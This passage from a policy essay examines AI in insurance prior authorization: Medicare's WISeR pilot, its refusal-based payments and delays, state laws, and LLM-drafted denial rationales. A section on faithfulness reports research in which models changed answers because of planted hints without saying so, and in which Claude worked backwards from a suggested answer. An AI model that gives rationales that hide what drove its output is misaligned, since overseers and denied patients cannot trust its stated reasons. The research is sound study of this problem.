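The company sends its decision to the doctor, with a copy to the patient. CMS supplies templates, and a company that writes its own needs CMS's approval. A refusal letter must contain:

- a tracking number to put on any bill for the service
- a "detailed explanation for the decision"
- notice that the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, and can ask for a faster review if delay could endanger the patient
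- instructions for requesting a conversation with one of the company's clinicians as part of a resubmission
- an explanation that the doctor can instead provide the service, have the claim denied and then appeal

This is more than Medicare requires in the first notice ending a nursing-home stay. The company must also suggest clinically appropriate alternatives to the treatment it refused. But CMS's list of contents doesn't include whether software recommended the refusal or what the clinician reviewed.

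A doctor who resubmits can add missing documents or correct mistakes. According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026), the company has three days to answer a resubmission, as it did for the original request. The conversation must be with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition, and it must lead to a decision within 24 hours.

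A formal appeal is much harder to get. The appeal is against a denied claim, so a provider must first give the treatment and submit a bill that Medicare is certain to refuse. The doctor must also warn the patient in writing that Medicare isn't expected to pay. KFF found that procedures involving nerve stimulators cost Medicare $17,200 on average in 2024, and few patients or clinics will want to risk that much for the right to appeal.

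### Payment from averted spending

The companies earn money from refusals and nothing from approvals. For each qualifying refusal, CMS pays

$$0.25\times B\times(1-d)\times q$$

Here $B$ is Medicare's average spending on a visit for that service in the region. The discount $d$ is the share of such claims in the state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that the company isn't paid for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier $q$ is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's scores on accuracy, timeliness and other measures.

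Suppose the average visit costs Medicare $1,000 and the discount is 4%. The company earns $240 for a refusal with the highest quality score and $216 with the lowest. It loses the payment if it approves a resubmission within 120 days, or if an appeal succeeds.

CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that this design discourages wrongful refusals. The company bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission but can be paid only once for the same patient and service, so it should want to decide correctly the first time. CMS also audits the companies' decisions against Medicare's coverage criteria and includes the results in their quality scores. It can withhold payment from companies that perform badly or remove them from the programme.

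The argument is sound when doctors persist, but if a doctor gives up after a wrongful refusal, the company keeps the $240 unless an audit finds the mistake and CMS acts on it. The quality multiplier is a weak deterrent by itself. Dropping from the best score to the worst costs the company $24 on each justified refusal, while each wrongful refusal that nobody overturns still brings in $216. Ignoring its review costs, the company comes out ahead if it has more than one such wrongful refusal for every nine justified ones. The threat of removal is probably the stronger deterrent.

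The audits also test whether a refusal was correct, which is different from whether a clinician reviewed it. If a clinician signed without reading anything and the software happened to be right, the decision would still follow the coverage criteria. CMS's public descriptions of the audits don't mention how long clinicians spend on a case or their *override rate*, the share of a model's adverse recommendations that they reject.

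### Approval rates and delays in the first months

In Texas, the contractor Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites these figures from Washington Post Intelligence without giving case counts. Medicare Advantage insurers, by comparison, approved more than 92% of requests at least partly in 2024. Abe Sutton, the director of CMS's Innovation Center, said he expected some difference at the start, and Cohere expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what to document.

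The increase from 62% to 84% has two possible explanations, which the published figures don't separate. Cohere's own doctors may have approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software did not approve, which would be good evidence that they were reviewing the cases. Or the requesting doctors may have resubmitted with better paperwork, which would mostly show that the original files were incomplete.

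The reports from Washington State are worse. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, presents an April 2026 survey of 16 hospitals by the state's hospital association. Waits had grown from about two weeks to between four and eight, although the report's text describes this as the time to get approval and its table as the time to complete the procedure. The University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers. Hospitals also said that denials often lacked a clear rationale. Cantwell opposes WISeR, and hospitals bear the cost of its paperwork, so neither is a neutral source.

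But CMS's own letters support some of these complaints. In March, the agency told Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete decision letters, and it questioned the company's pattern of denials, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* states that a board-certified physician reviews every non-affirmation. Both could be true, since the reviewing physician may have had a good reason that the letter left out. But a doctor who receives a blank letter doesn't know which document to add before resubmitting.

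CMS found other failures that had little to do with clinical judgment. In February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, and the Arizona contractor, Zyter, had sent no letters. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, accepted full responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes.

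The delays also affected patients whose treatment was eventually approved. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), a KFF Health News article, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for an injection in his spine. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later. Doctors in Texas have been somewhat more positive. The president of the Texas Medical Association called updates to the process there encouraging in the association's article *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*.

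### What the records lawsuit seeks

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act. The group wants the agency's contracts with the companies, any tests of their software for accuracy, bias or invented content, and any audits or evaluations of the programme.

EFF has published roughly 1,000 pages of records, which show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days. EFF regards the records as evidence of widespread delays and harm to patients. They support the claim about delays, but a count of refusals can't show how many were wrong. CMS would also expect a high refusal rate if many of the procedures were wasteful.

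The records also show that about a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Ohio's early approval rates may therefore be no evidence of how the company reviews requests.

EFF still has little information about how the companies' software works. CMS is continuing to release records, and test results would be the most useful. But interpreting them would also require seeing the screens and instructions that the companies give their clinicians.

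### Care that doctors stopped providing

The best evidence so far on WISeR's overall effect is a study in JAMA by researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota. According to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), they used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer spinal steroid injections than the researchers expected from trends elsewhere. Use of the other services they studied was nearly 20% lower. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

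The lead researcher, Hannah Neprash, said the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. CMS would count a fall in unnecessary procedures as a success and points out that such procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. But some of the drop in care may reflect the early backlogs, which would also explain why the gap narrowed.

Some doctors may also have stopped requesting treatments that they expected the companies to refuse or that weren't worth the paperwork. Patients whose doctors never made a request have no denial to appeal, so rules about what a denial must explain can't help them. The companies don't gain from these cases, because CMS pays them only for requests and claims they refuse.

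Congress could still stop the pilot. In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would bar federal spending on it. That bill stalled, and the temporary law funding the government expires on 11 December 2026.

### How five state laws divide the work

State laws don't govern WISeR, because traditional Medicare is a federal programme. But they apply to many private health plans, and legislators have tried several ways to keep software from making denials.

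California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, and that person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its output solely on data about a group of patients, and state regulators may inspect the software.

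Maryland's HB 820, in force since October 2025, closely follows California's wording. It bars software from replacing a health professional's role in the decision and lets the insurance commissioner inspect the software. Insurers must also report to the commissioner whether they used such software in their denials.

Nebraska's LB 77 is narrower. Since January 2026, it has barred an AI-based algorithm from being the "sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary. The company reviewing the care must disclose its use of such algorithms to the state, to doctors in its network, to patients and on its website.

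Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, looks stricter. A company reviewing care may not use an automated decision system to make a denial "wholly or partly". The definition includes systems that only suggest or recommend a decision. The insurance commissioner may at any time inspect how a company uses such a system.

Under Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, an insurer's medical director must personally review a denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This applies equally to recommendations from a model and from a nurse.

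### A ten-second agreement under each type of law

Suppose an insurer covers a spinal injection only after six weeks of physiotherapy. Its software finds no record of the physiotherapy and recommends denying the request. A medical director reads the recommendation and agrees after ten seconds, without opening the patient's file. A scanned letter on page nine of the file documents the physiotherapy, but the software could not read it.

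| Type of rule | Examples | Is the refusal lawful under this rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI may not be the only basis for a denial | Nebraska | Arguably, because a doctor agreed |
| AI may not make a denial even in part | Texas | Not if recommending a denial counts as partly making it |
| A clinician must use independent judgment or consider the patient's case | Arizona, California | No |
| The insurer must disclose its use of AI | Nebraska, Utah | Yes, if it made the disclosure |
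| Regulators may inspect the tool | California, Maryland, Texas | Yes, but an inspection might expose the problem |

Nebraska's rule bars insurers from using an algorithm as the "sole basis" for a denial. The insurer will say that the denial had two bases, the algorithm and the doctor's agreement. The patient can answer that the doctor added nothing, so the algorithm was the only real basis. The patient's argument is better in substance, but the words "sole basis" make it easy for an insurer to defend any denial that a doctor signed.

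The scope of the Texas rule depends on what it means to make a decision partly. The insurer could argue that the software only made a recommendation and the doctor alone made the decision. But the legislature deliberately included systems that only recommend, which would be odd if a recommendation could never count as part of the decision. If it counts whenever it influences the doctor, as the patient would argue, the rule also covers a doctor who spends twenty minutes on the file and is partly persuaded by the software. An insurer could avoid that risk by hiding adverse recommendations from its doctors. This would probably improve the reviews, because the doctors would have to read the file to find a reason for refusing.

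Arizona's rule fits these facts well because the doctor relied solely on a recommendation and exercised no independent judgment. But this is hard to prove, since the doctor can claim to have thought about the case and ten seconds of thought leaves little evidence.

California's rule is easier to enforce because it specifies what the clinician must consider. If the insurer's system records which documents a reviewer opens, a regulator can see that a doctor never opened the patient's history. A doctor could still open the file and ignore it, but that is harder to do very quickly. The rule also gives a conscientious doctor a reason to resist a target of several hundred cases a day.

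Disclosure rules would not have helped this patient much, because a general statement that her insurer uses AI, such as Utah requires, would not have told her that the software had overlooked page nine. If her denial letter had said "our software found no record of physiotherapy," she could have sent the scanned letter again the same day.

Inspection could reveal a pattern that no single patient can see. If a regulator finds thousands of cases in which doctors agreed with the tool within ten seconds, it has good reason to ask how they reviewed those cases. But a right to inspect the tool helps less if the regulator examines only the software and not the records of the people using it.

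These laws mostly govern who can refuse care, so they do less to regulate software that chooses which cases get reviewed, or when. California's ban on delaying care might apply when software puts a request in a long queue for human review. An insurer would answer that the software only passed the request on and made no finding about medical necessity.

### Why state rules miss many employer plans

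ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employer health plans. It makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance, which is why the judge in the California case against Cigna allowed a state-law claim to continue. But ERISA also forbids states from treating an employer's plan as an insurance company. The exception therefore doesn't apply when an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself, even if it hires an insurer to process the claims.

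About two-thirds of American workers with employer coverage are in plans of this kind, though most patients don't know which kind they have. The same doctor, using the same software, could refuse claims from two neighbours in Los Angeles who carry cards from the same insurer. SB 1120 would protect the neighbour whose employer bought insurance, but probably not the one whose employer pays the claims itself.

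ERISA also limits what patients can do when a state rule does apply. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court held that patients could not use a Texas law to seek damages for an employer plan's refusal to cover care. Enforcement therefore falls largely to state regulators, who must find the violations themselves. Federal law broadly overrides state law for Medicare Advantage plans, so these statutes would not protect the man with the broken hip either.

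### Oliva's proposal for federal review

Jennifer Oliva, whose article Monahan reviewed, wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate insurers' coverage algorithms much as it regulates medical devices. The FDA already evaluates some software that doctors use to diagnose or treat patients, and Oliva argues that software that determines whether patients can get treatment also affects their health.

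The main advantage of an FDA requirement is that it would apply to the tool itself, regardless of whether an employer paid its own claims or the patient was in Medicare Advantage. The developer would also have to produce evidence before insurers used the tool, whereas patients now have to discover problems afterwards through lawsuits.

The FDA may lack the authority to regulate insurers' software. The legal definition of a device centres on products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and an insurer can say that its software only decides what to pay for. Congress might have to change the definition.

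FDA review would also suit some tools better than others. The FDA could test whether software reliably finds physiotherapy in patients' records, including scanned letters, and whether a forecast of nursing-home stays is accurate for stroke patients. But it would find it much harder to test in advance whether an insurer's managers will treat the forecast as a deadline, or whether its doctors will open the patient's file. Those depend on how each insurer uses the tool, so FDA approval would need to be combined with a rule like California's about what the clinician must do.

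### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. The order directed the Commerce Department to identify such laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also called for legislation to override them. The National Health Law Program has warned that federal AI policy threatens state reforms of prior authorization.

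An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The administration would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new statute overriding it. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, courts generally don't read a federal statute as overriding state insurance regulation unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. A general federal law on AI that didn't mention insurance might therefore leave SB 1120 in place, though Congress could override it by saying so clearly.

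Nebraska's and Texas's limits apply only to algorithms, which makes them obvious targets for a federal law against state regulation of AI. Arizona requires independent medical judgment whatever the source of the recommendation. A state could require the same of a doctor who reviews a nurse's notes, so it would be hard to argue that Arizona's rule regulates AI.

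## Denial reasons drafted by a language model

Arizona requires medical directors to exercise independent judgment, but a director may still start from a denial drafted by a language model. In such a system, the model reads the patient's record, compares it with the coverage policy, recommends an outcome and writes the rationale. The rationale may cite the right policy and state every fact about the patient accurately, yet leave out what made the model recommend a denial.

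### How the drafting systems work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes sample instructions for this job that insurers can adapt. In one version of its *Prior Authorization Review Skill*, Claude works in two stages. In the first, it checks the doctor's registration and the billing codes, finds the Medicare coverage policy, matches clinical facts from the record to the policy's criteria, and recommends approval, denial or a request for more information. In the second, after the recommendation has been confirmed or overridden, Claude writes the letter. A denial letter includes specific reasons, policy references and appeal rights. Anthropic says it aims to cut a review from 30–60 minutes to under five.

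In this version, an unmet criterion leads to an automatic denial and insufficient evidence to a request for more. In another version of the *Prior Authorization Review Skill*, Claude by default recommends only approval or a request for more information, and a professional must confirm every decision. Insurers can change either default by editing a text file. Anthropic's *How to use the Prior Auth Review sample skill with Claude* describes the skill as a starting point whose checks a human reviewer is expected to verify.

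Claude writes the letter after the decision, so it may have to justify an outcome it did not recommend. For example, if a reviewer overrides Claude's recommendation to approve, Claude would write the reasons for the refusal.

Some companies reviewing requests for Medicare's WISeR pilot use similar pipelines. In Oklahoma, Humata Health's software selects the relevant Medicare policy, matches the submitted records to its criteria, and produces a summary and a recommendation. Requests that the software would approve skip human review. The rest go to a nurse or doctor, who is meant to focus on the criteria the software found unmet. Humata wants to cut clinicians' review time by more than half.

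Genzeon, New Jersey's contractor, uses generative AI with human review, according to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*. Genzeon says that its platform approves some requests automatically and leaves the rest to clinical staff, and that it met the three-day deadline in all 12,609 cases it handled in its first quarter. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the backlog of New Jersey decision letters that CMS found in February, unless Genzeon measured the time to the decision rather than to the letter.

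Mello and colleagues worry that an AI-written summary can give the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without such a summary or a recommended denial.

### How accurate the models are

In Medical Economics' *'AI is never used to deny care'* (2026), Brian Covino, chief medical officer of the Texas contractor Cohere Health, says his company's trained models extract information from medical documents more accurately than people do, but he gives no accuracy figures. He also says that prompting doctors' offices for missing documents, such as an MRI scan, has reduced missing-information problems by 30% to 40%.

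The Duke Institute for Health Innovation has published more detailed results for a tool that checks a patient's chart against an insurer's criteria before the hospital sends its authorization request. In 83 past cases involving three drugs, the tool got the authorization status right every time and made 7 errors on 970 individual criteria. But when its output was wrong, the developers refined the prompt or added data and retested the same case, so the tool may do worse on new cases.

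A Korean benchmark suggests that such errors would be more likely when there isn't enough information to decide a case. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* gave six models the official coverage guidelines for three gynaecological cancers and 222 cases, each of which was eligible, ineligible or impossible to determine. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% to 88.7%. The models correctly classified 86.5% to 98.6% of the eligible and ineligible cases, but only 44.6% to 70.3% of the undeterminable ones. In the rest, they gave a verdict that the information didn't support.

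This kind of error could be harmful in the stricter version of Anthropic's skill. If a record doesn't mention physiotherapy, the insurer should ask whether the patient had any. A model that treats the omission as a failed criterion would cause an automatic denial instead.

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could handle a whole review. It simulated an insurer's office with 25 cases and a large handbook of policies and procedures. The model had to take in each request, check the policy, pass the case through nurse and physician stages, and issue a decision. It passed only if the final records were correct and another model judged its written work adequate. The best system, using Claude Opus 4.6, passed 41.3% of the time. Another, using GPT-5.5, passed 32.0% of the time, but only 2.7% when it had to work through all 25 cases in one session.

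One wrong step was enough to fail a case, so these scores can't be compared with Duke's. AI companies have also released stronger models since. The types of error are more informative. The researchers classified failures across insurers' reviews, doctors' requests and care management. Clinical reasoning errors accounted for 35.4% of failures, misread policy criteria for 13.2% and invented facts for only 0.8%. A reviewer who checks only that the draft's facts appear in the record would therefore miss most of the errors.

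### Why a correct rationale can be unfaithful

Suppose the policy requires six weeks of physiotherapy, the record shows none, and the draft gives that as the reason for refusal. A clinician can confirm that the reason is correct by checking the record and the policy. To find out whether it is faithful, she would have to know whether the missing physiotherapy affected the model's recommendation.

A language model writes its rationale by producing text that fits the record, the policy and the recommendation, not by consulting a log of its own computation. If the record fails any criterion, a capable model can find that criterion and write a good paragraph about it, even if something else led to the recommendation.

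Models can also write strong arguments for approval. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models on writing requests on behalf of doctors in 45 physician-validated scenarios. Each model averaged above 97% for content, and the researchers detected no clinical hallucinations. A model that can write a strong letter for either side can also write a good rationale for a recommendation it reached some other way.

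A model's step-by-step reasoning may not help much either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The similarity score for the reasoning behind opposite answers was 96% of the score for the reasoning behind matching answers. Only GPT-4o's reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed.

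### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by planting something that changes its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models began choosing "A" for new questions even when it was wrong, and almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Later that year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. On some tasks the answers hardly changed, which suggested that those answers didn't depend much on the written reasoning.

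Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed rationale isn't necessarily more honest.

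*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared this reasoning with the answer that a user sees. It used 498 questions, six kinds of misleading hint and 12 models whose weights are public. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of those cases, the reasoning showed awareness of the hint but the visible answer did not. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. (Some models might have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint.)

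A denial letter corresponds to the visible answer in this experiment, so an insurer that keeps just the letter may discard the model's only mention of what influenced it.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers score the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic scoring methods to the same models' reasoning and obtained overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The methods differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that appealed to the user's opinion. Both rates are far above Anthropic's, but the studies used different models and scoring methods, so the difference doesn't show that models have become more honest.

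These experiments used quiz questions and artificial hints. A model checking a dozen coverage criteria might rely more on its written reasoning, which could make that reasoning more faithful. But medical records can also contain hints, such as a note that another insurer refused the same treatment. The patient's background can also affect a model's recommendation. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* cites a study by Omar and colleagues in which models recommended invasive treatment more often for patients who were Black, LGBTQIA+ or homeless. A rationale that lists only clinical criteria would not reveal this influence.

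### Altering the record and running the model again

An insurer can test a drafted reason without examining the model's internals. Suppose a patient needs a spinal injection that her policy covers only after six weeks of physical therapy and a recent MRI. Her record documents neither, and it includes an old letter from another insurer refusing the same injection. The model recommends refusal and drafts the reason "no documented trial of physical therapy".

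The insurer adds a note documenting six weeks of therapy, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the model again. If the model now recommends approval, the missing therapy was probably decisive. If it still recommends refusal but cites the missing scan, the therapy was not decisive.

The first reason may still be true. The patient may have two grounds for refusal that are each sufficient, like the family barred from public housing by both its assets and its home. To find out, the insurer has to try several versions of the record. The table gives invented results for two models, each run 20 times on every version.

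| Record | Refusals by model A | Refusals by model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As submitted | 19 | 18 |
| Therapy added | 18 | 17 |
| Scan added | 19 | 18 |
| Therapy and scan added | 1 | 16 |
| Nothing added, old refusal letter removed | 19 | 3 |

Model A follows the policy. It refuses the injection if either item is missing and approves it once the record contains both. The draft was accurate but incomplete, and the letter should list both items. Otherwise the patient could complete six weeks of therapy and then be denied again because the scan is missing.

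Model B hardly responds to the therapy or the scan, but removing the old letter almost eliminates its refusals. The missing therapy is still a valid ground for denial under the policy, but it didn't drive model B's recommendation. Without the old letter, model B usually approves an injection that the policy doesn't cover, which is a second problem.

A single rerun could mislead the insurer. Suppose a model refuses the same request 70% of the time, whether or not the record includes therapy. If the insurer adds the therapy note after one refusal and reruns the model, there is a 30% chance of an approval, which would make the therapy look decisive although it had no effect.

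Real models vary in how consistent they are. Chen and colleagues ran each of their 25 insurer cases three times. The system using GPT-5.5 passed three cases every time and another nine only some of the time, whereas the one using Claude Opus 4.6 had only one such mixed case. (These figures count whether the whole review was correct, so the recommendation itself may have varied less.)

The altered record must also be realistic. A note about six weeks of therapy usually reports whether the therapy helped. If the added note says it didn't, the patient's case for the injection is stronger, so the insurer has changed two facts at once. If another page says that she declined therapy, the new note contradicts it, and the contradiction may affect the model's output. Computing Shapley values by switching correlated inputs one at a time creates a similar problem.

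The test covers only the changes someone thinks to try, so nobody would discover model B's reliance on the old letter without suspecting it. The insurer must also keep the exact model version and instructions, since an updated model could respond differently.

Doctors in the WISeR pilot can run a rough version of this test by resubmitting a request with the document that the first letter cited as missing. If the second refusal cites a scan that was also missing the first time, the first letter was incomplete. The doctor still can't tell whether the software or the clinician caused the new refusal, because both may have reviewed the case again.

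### Letting explicit rules supply the reason

A language model can also write rules for ordinary software to apply. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes such a system. (Hassanzadeh works at Optum AI, part of UnitedHealth Group.) A trained search model first finds the policy passages that govern a procedure. A language model then describes the procedure with yes-or-no attributes and turns the passages into if-then rules. A rules engine identifies which rule applies, and a human reviewer makes the coverage decision.

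They report that the system cut the cost of running language models by 44% and improved accuracy by 4.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. It also explains its last step faithfully, because the reviewer sees the same rule that the software applied.

The language model may still have misread the policy when it wrote the rule. The system also works from procedure codes and policy documents, not patients' records. It could identify a rule requiring therapy, but an insurer would need another way to determine whether the patient had completed the therapy. If the insurer used another language model for that, it would still have to check the model's findings.

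### What tools can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers also examine a model's internal activity. They can train a second model to break that activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then trace which features contributed to an output, and check the result by suppressing a feature to see whether the output changes.

In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers described a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. Features associated with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt hadn't named it. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested a different symptom. In another experiment, they gave Claude a hard calculation and a suggested answer. Claude's written working looked like an ordinary calculation,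 but a trace of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer.

The second example is close to what an insurer would need for model B. A similar trace might show that the old refusal letter influenced the recommendation, even if nobody had thought to remove it from the record.

But the researchers obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and tracing even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. These figures are from early 2025, so newer tools may do better. Still, a medical record can run to hundreds of pages, and an insurer that uses a commercial model through a vendor usually can't inspect the model's internal activity.

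A *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, takes less compute to run. It might detect that the model represents the patient as homeless, but it can't establish on its own that this affected the recommendation.

None of the insurers, WISeR contractors or studies discussed here reports using such tools to produce or check the reasons for a real denial, but companies disclose little about their software and may use them privately. Even a successful trace could not serve by itself as the legal reason for a denial, because a list of active features doesn't explain why a patient fails a coverage criterion. But a trace could give an insurer grounds to reject a drafted reason that played no part in the recommendation.

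### Whether the model's reasons matter legally

An insurer could object that patients are entitled to a valid reason that a clinician has adopted, not to an account of the model's computation. In the same way, a judge may sign an opinion that a clerk drafted, and nobody asks what first led the clerk to that view, because the reasons become the judge's own once the judge has considered and adopted them.

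People are also unreliable about their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why. A medical director may likewise be influenced by an old refusal letter but sincerely cite physical therapy as the reason.

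The insurer's argument is convincing when the clinician has read the record, found no therapy in it, and would have refused for that reason without the draft. The missing therapy is then the actual reason for the denial, even if the old letter led to the model's recommendation. A drafted letter can also satisfy *D. K.* if it addresses the patient's evidence.

The argument is much weaker if the clinician signs the draft without assessing the case, because her signature doesn't make the missing therapy a reason that anyone relied on. Regulation B's accuracy requirement bars a lender from citing a valid ground that played no part in its credit decision. The employer-plan rule is less explicit, but "specific reason" naturally means the reason the plan refused, not one that would have justified refusing.

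This duty applies even though people also rationalize their decisions. Discrimination law, for example, already lets employees challenge an employer's stated reason as a pretext. A model is also easier to test for rationalization than a person is. An insurer can run a saved model on twenty altered copies of a record, but a doctor who has read the original would remember it when reviewing the copies.

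## Dividing responsibility between the model and the reviewer

An insurer could measure how many denials a model's recommendation adds by giving the same records to two groups of doctors and showing the recommendation to only one group. It would need two groups because a doctor who has already reviewed a record can't review it afresh. The comparison wouldn't settle who is legally responsible for the added denials, because the legal test depends on how the decision process is set up.

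| Case | What the model did | What the person could see and change | Legal test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car loan, score of 641 | Scored the applicant, which sent her to an underwriter | The whole file; could approve or decline | Which component did she fail? |
| SCHUFA | Estimated the chance of repayment | The score but generally not its logic; could depart from it | Did the bank draw strongly on the score? |
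| PxDx | Compared the codes on a bill with a list | By Cigna's account, the codes, the policy and basic claim details; could refuse to sign | Did a medical director decide, as the plan promised? |
| nH Predict | Forecast the length of a stay | Coordinators could move the review date but not deny care; medical directors saw clinical records and could end coverage | Did clinicians decide, as the plan documents promised? |

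The underwriter had both the authority to change a decision and the information to do it well. Cigna's doctors had mainly the authority, and UnitedHealth's coordinators had mainly the information.

The legal tests can also give different results for the same reviewer. Suppose a medical director reads every file thoroughly and agrees with the model 98% of the time because the model is good. She has kept the plan's promise of a clinician's decision, yet a European court might find from the 98% agreement rate that the company draws strongly on the model. Conversely, an insurer whose doctors often overrule the model looks independent of it overall, but a patient whose file nobody opened still hasn't had a clinician's decision.

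### What a flag adds and what it prevents

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. A model approves 800 automatically and flags the other 200 for denial. Reviewers deny 180 of those, so the override rate is 10%.

To work out what the model contributed, we need two more numbers, which an insurer wouldn't normally have. Suppose the same reviewers would deny 110 of the 200 if they saw them without the flag, and 40 of the 800 if they reviewed those too.

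| Requests | Denials with the model | Denials without it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 flagged | 180 | 110 | +70 |
| 800 approved automatically | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| All 1,000 | 180 | 150 | +30 |

The insurer could truthfully report that the model adds only 30 denials. But that is the net result of the flag's influence on reviewers, which adds 70, and the model's selection of cases, which prevents 40 among different people. Preventing those 40 denials doesn't help anyone who was refused treatment because of the flag.

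If the flag never turns a denial into an approval, the 110 people whom reviewers would have denied anyway are all among the 180 who were denied. The other 70 (39%) would have been approved without the flag. The share could be higher if some flags do turn denials into approvals, for example because a weak stated reason prompts the reviewer to look for the missing document. At most, all 20 people approved despite a flag would otherwise have been denied, and the flag caused 90 of the 180 denials (50%).

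The totals don't identify these people. In most civil cases, a plaintiff must show that her account is more likely than not to be true. None of the 180 people could show from the totals alone that the flag probably caused her denial, even though it caused at least 70 of the denials.

The override rate doesn't measure any of this. The rate would also be 10% if reviewers would have denied 180 of the 200 cases without the flag, meaning the flag had no overall effect, or if they would have denied only 20.

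A model can have a large influence and still be right. The flag may have led reviewers to 70 real exclusions that they would otherwise have missed.

### Why splitting the credit equally fails

Shapley values might seem suited to dividing responsibility between a model and a doctor, since they were designed to divide joint winnings. Suppose the insurer denies a request only if the model flags it and a doctor signs. Let $v$ be 1 if the steps in question produce a denial and 0 if they don't. The flag's share is

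$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{flag})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{flag, signature})-v(\text{signature})\bigr]=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(1)=\tfrac12$$

The calculation assigns the other half of the responsibility to the doctor's signature. The result is the same whether she studied the record for twenty minutes or clicked after a fifth of a second, because the calculation includes only whether she signed. A company could reduce the model's share to a third by requiring a nurse to approve each denial too, even if the nurse approves everything.

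The calculation is more informative if it divides responsibility between the flag and the patient's file, rather than between the flag and the signature. Suppose the file justifies a denial. A careful doctor refuses only if the flag brings her the case and the file is weak, so the flag and the file each get half the responsibility. A rubber-stamping doctor would refuse any flagged case whatever the file contained, so the flag gets all of it. But computing these shares requires knowing what the doctor would have done with a stronger file, which is the fact in dispute. The altered-record test can show how a model would respond to a different file, but finding out how people respond to a wrong recommendation takes experiments on groups of reviewers.

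### Whether reviewers catch a model's mistakes

Some of the best early evidence comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. Staff decided which calls to investigate, but they needed a supervisor's approval to skip the highest-risk cases, which were labelled "mandatory". The fault later gave the tool wrong inputs, which made some scores wrong.

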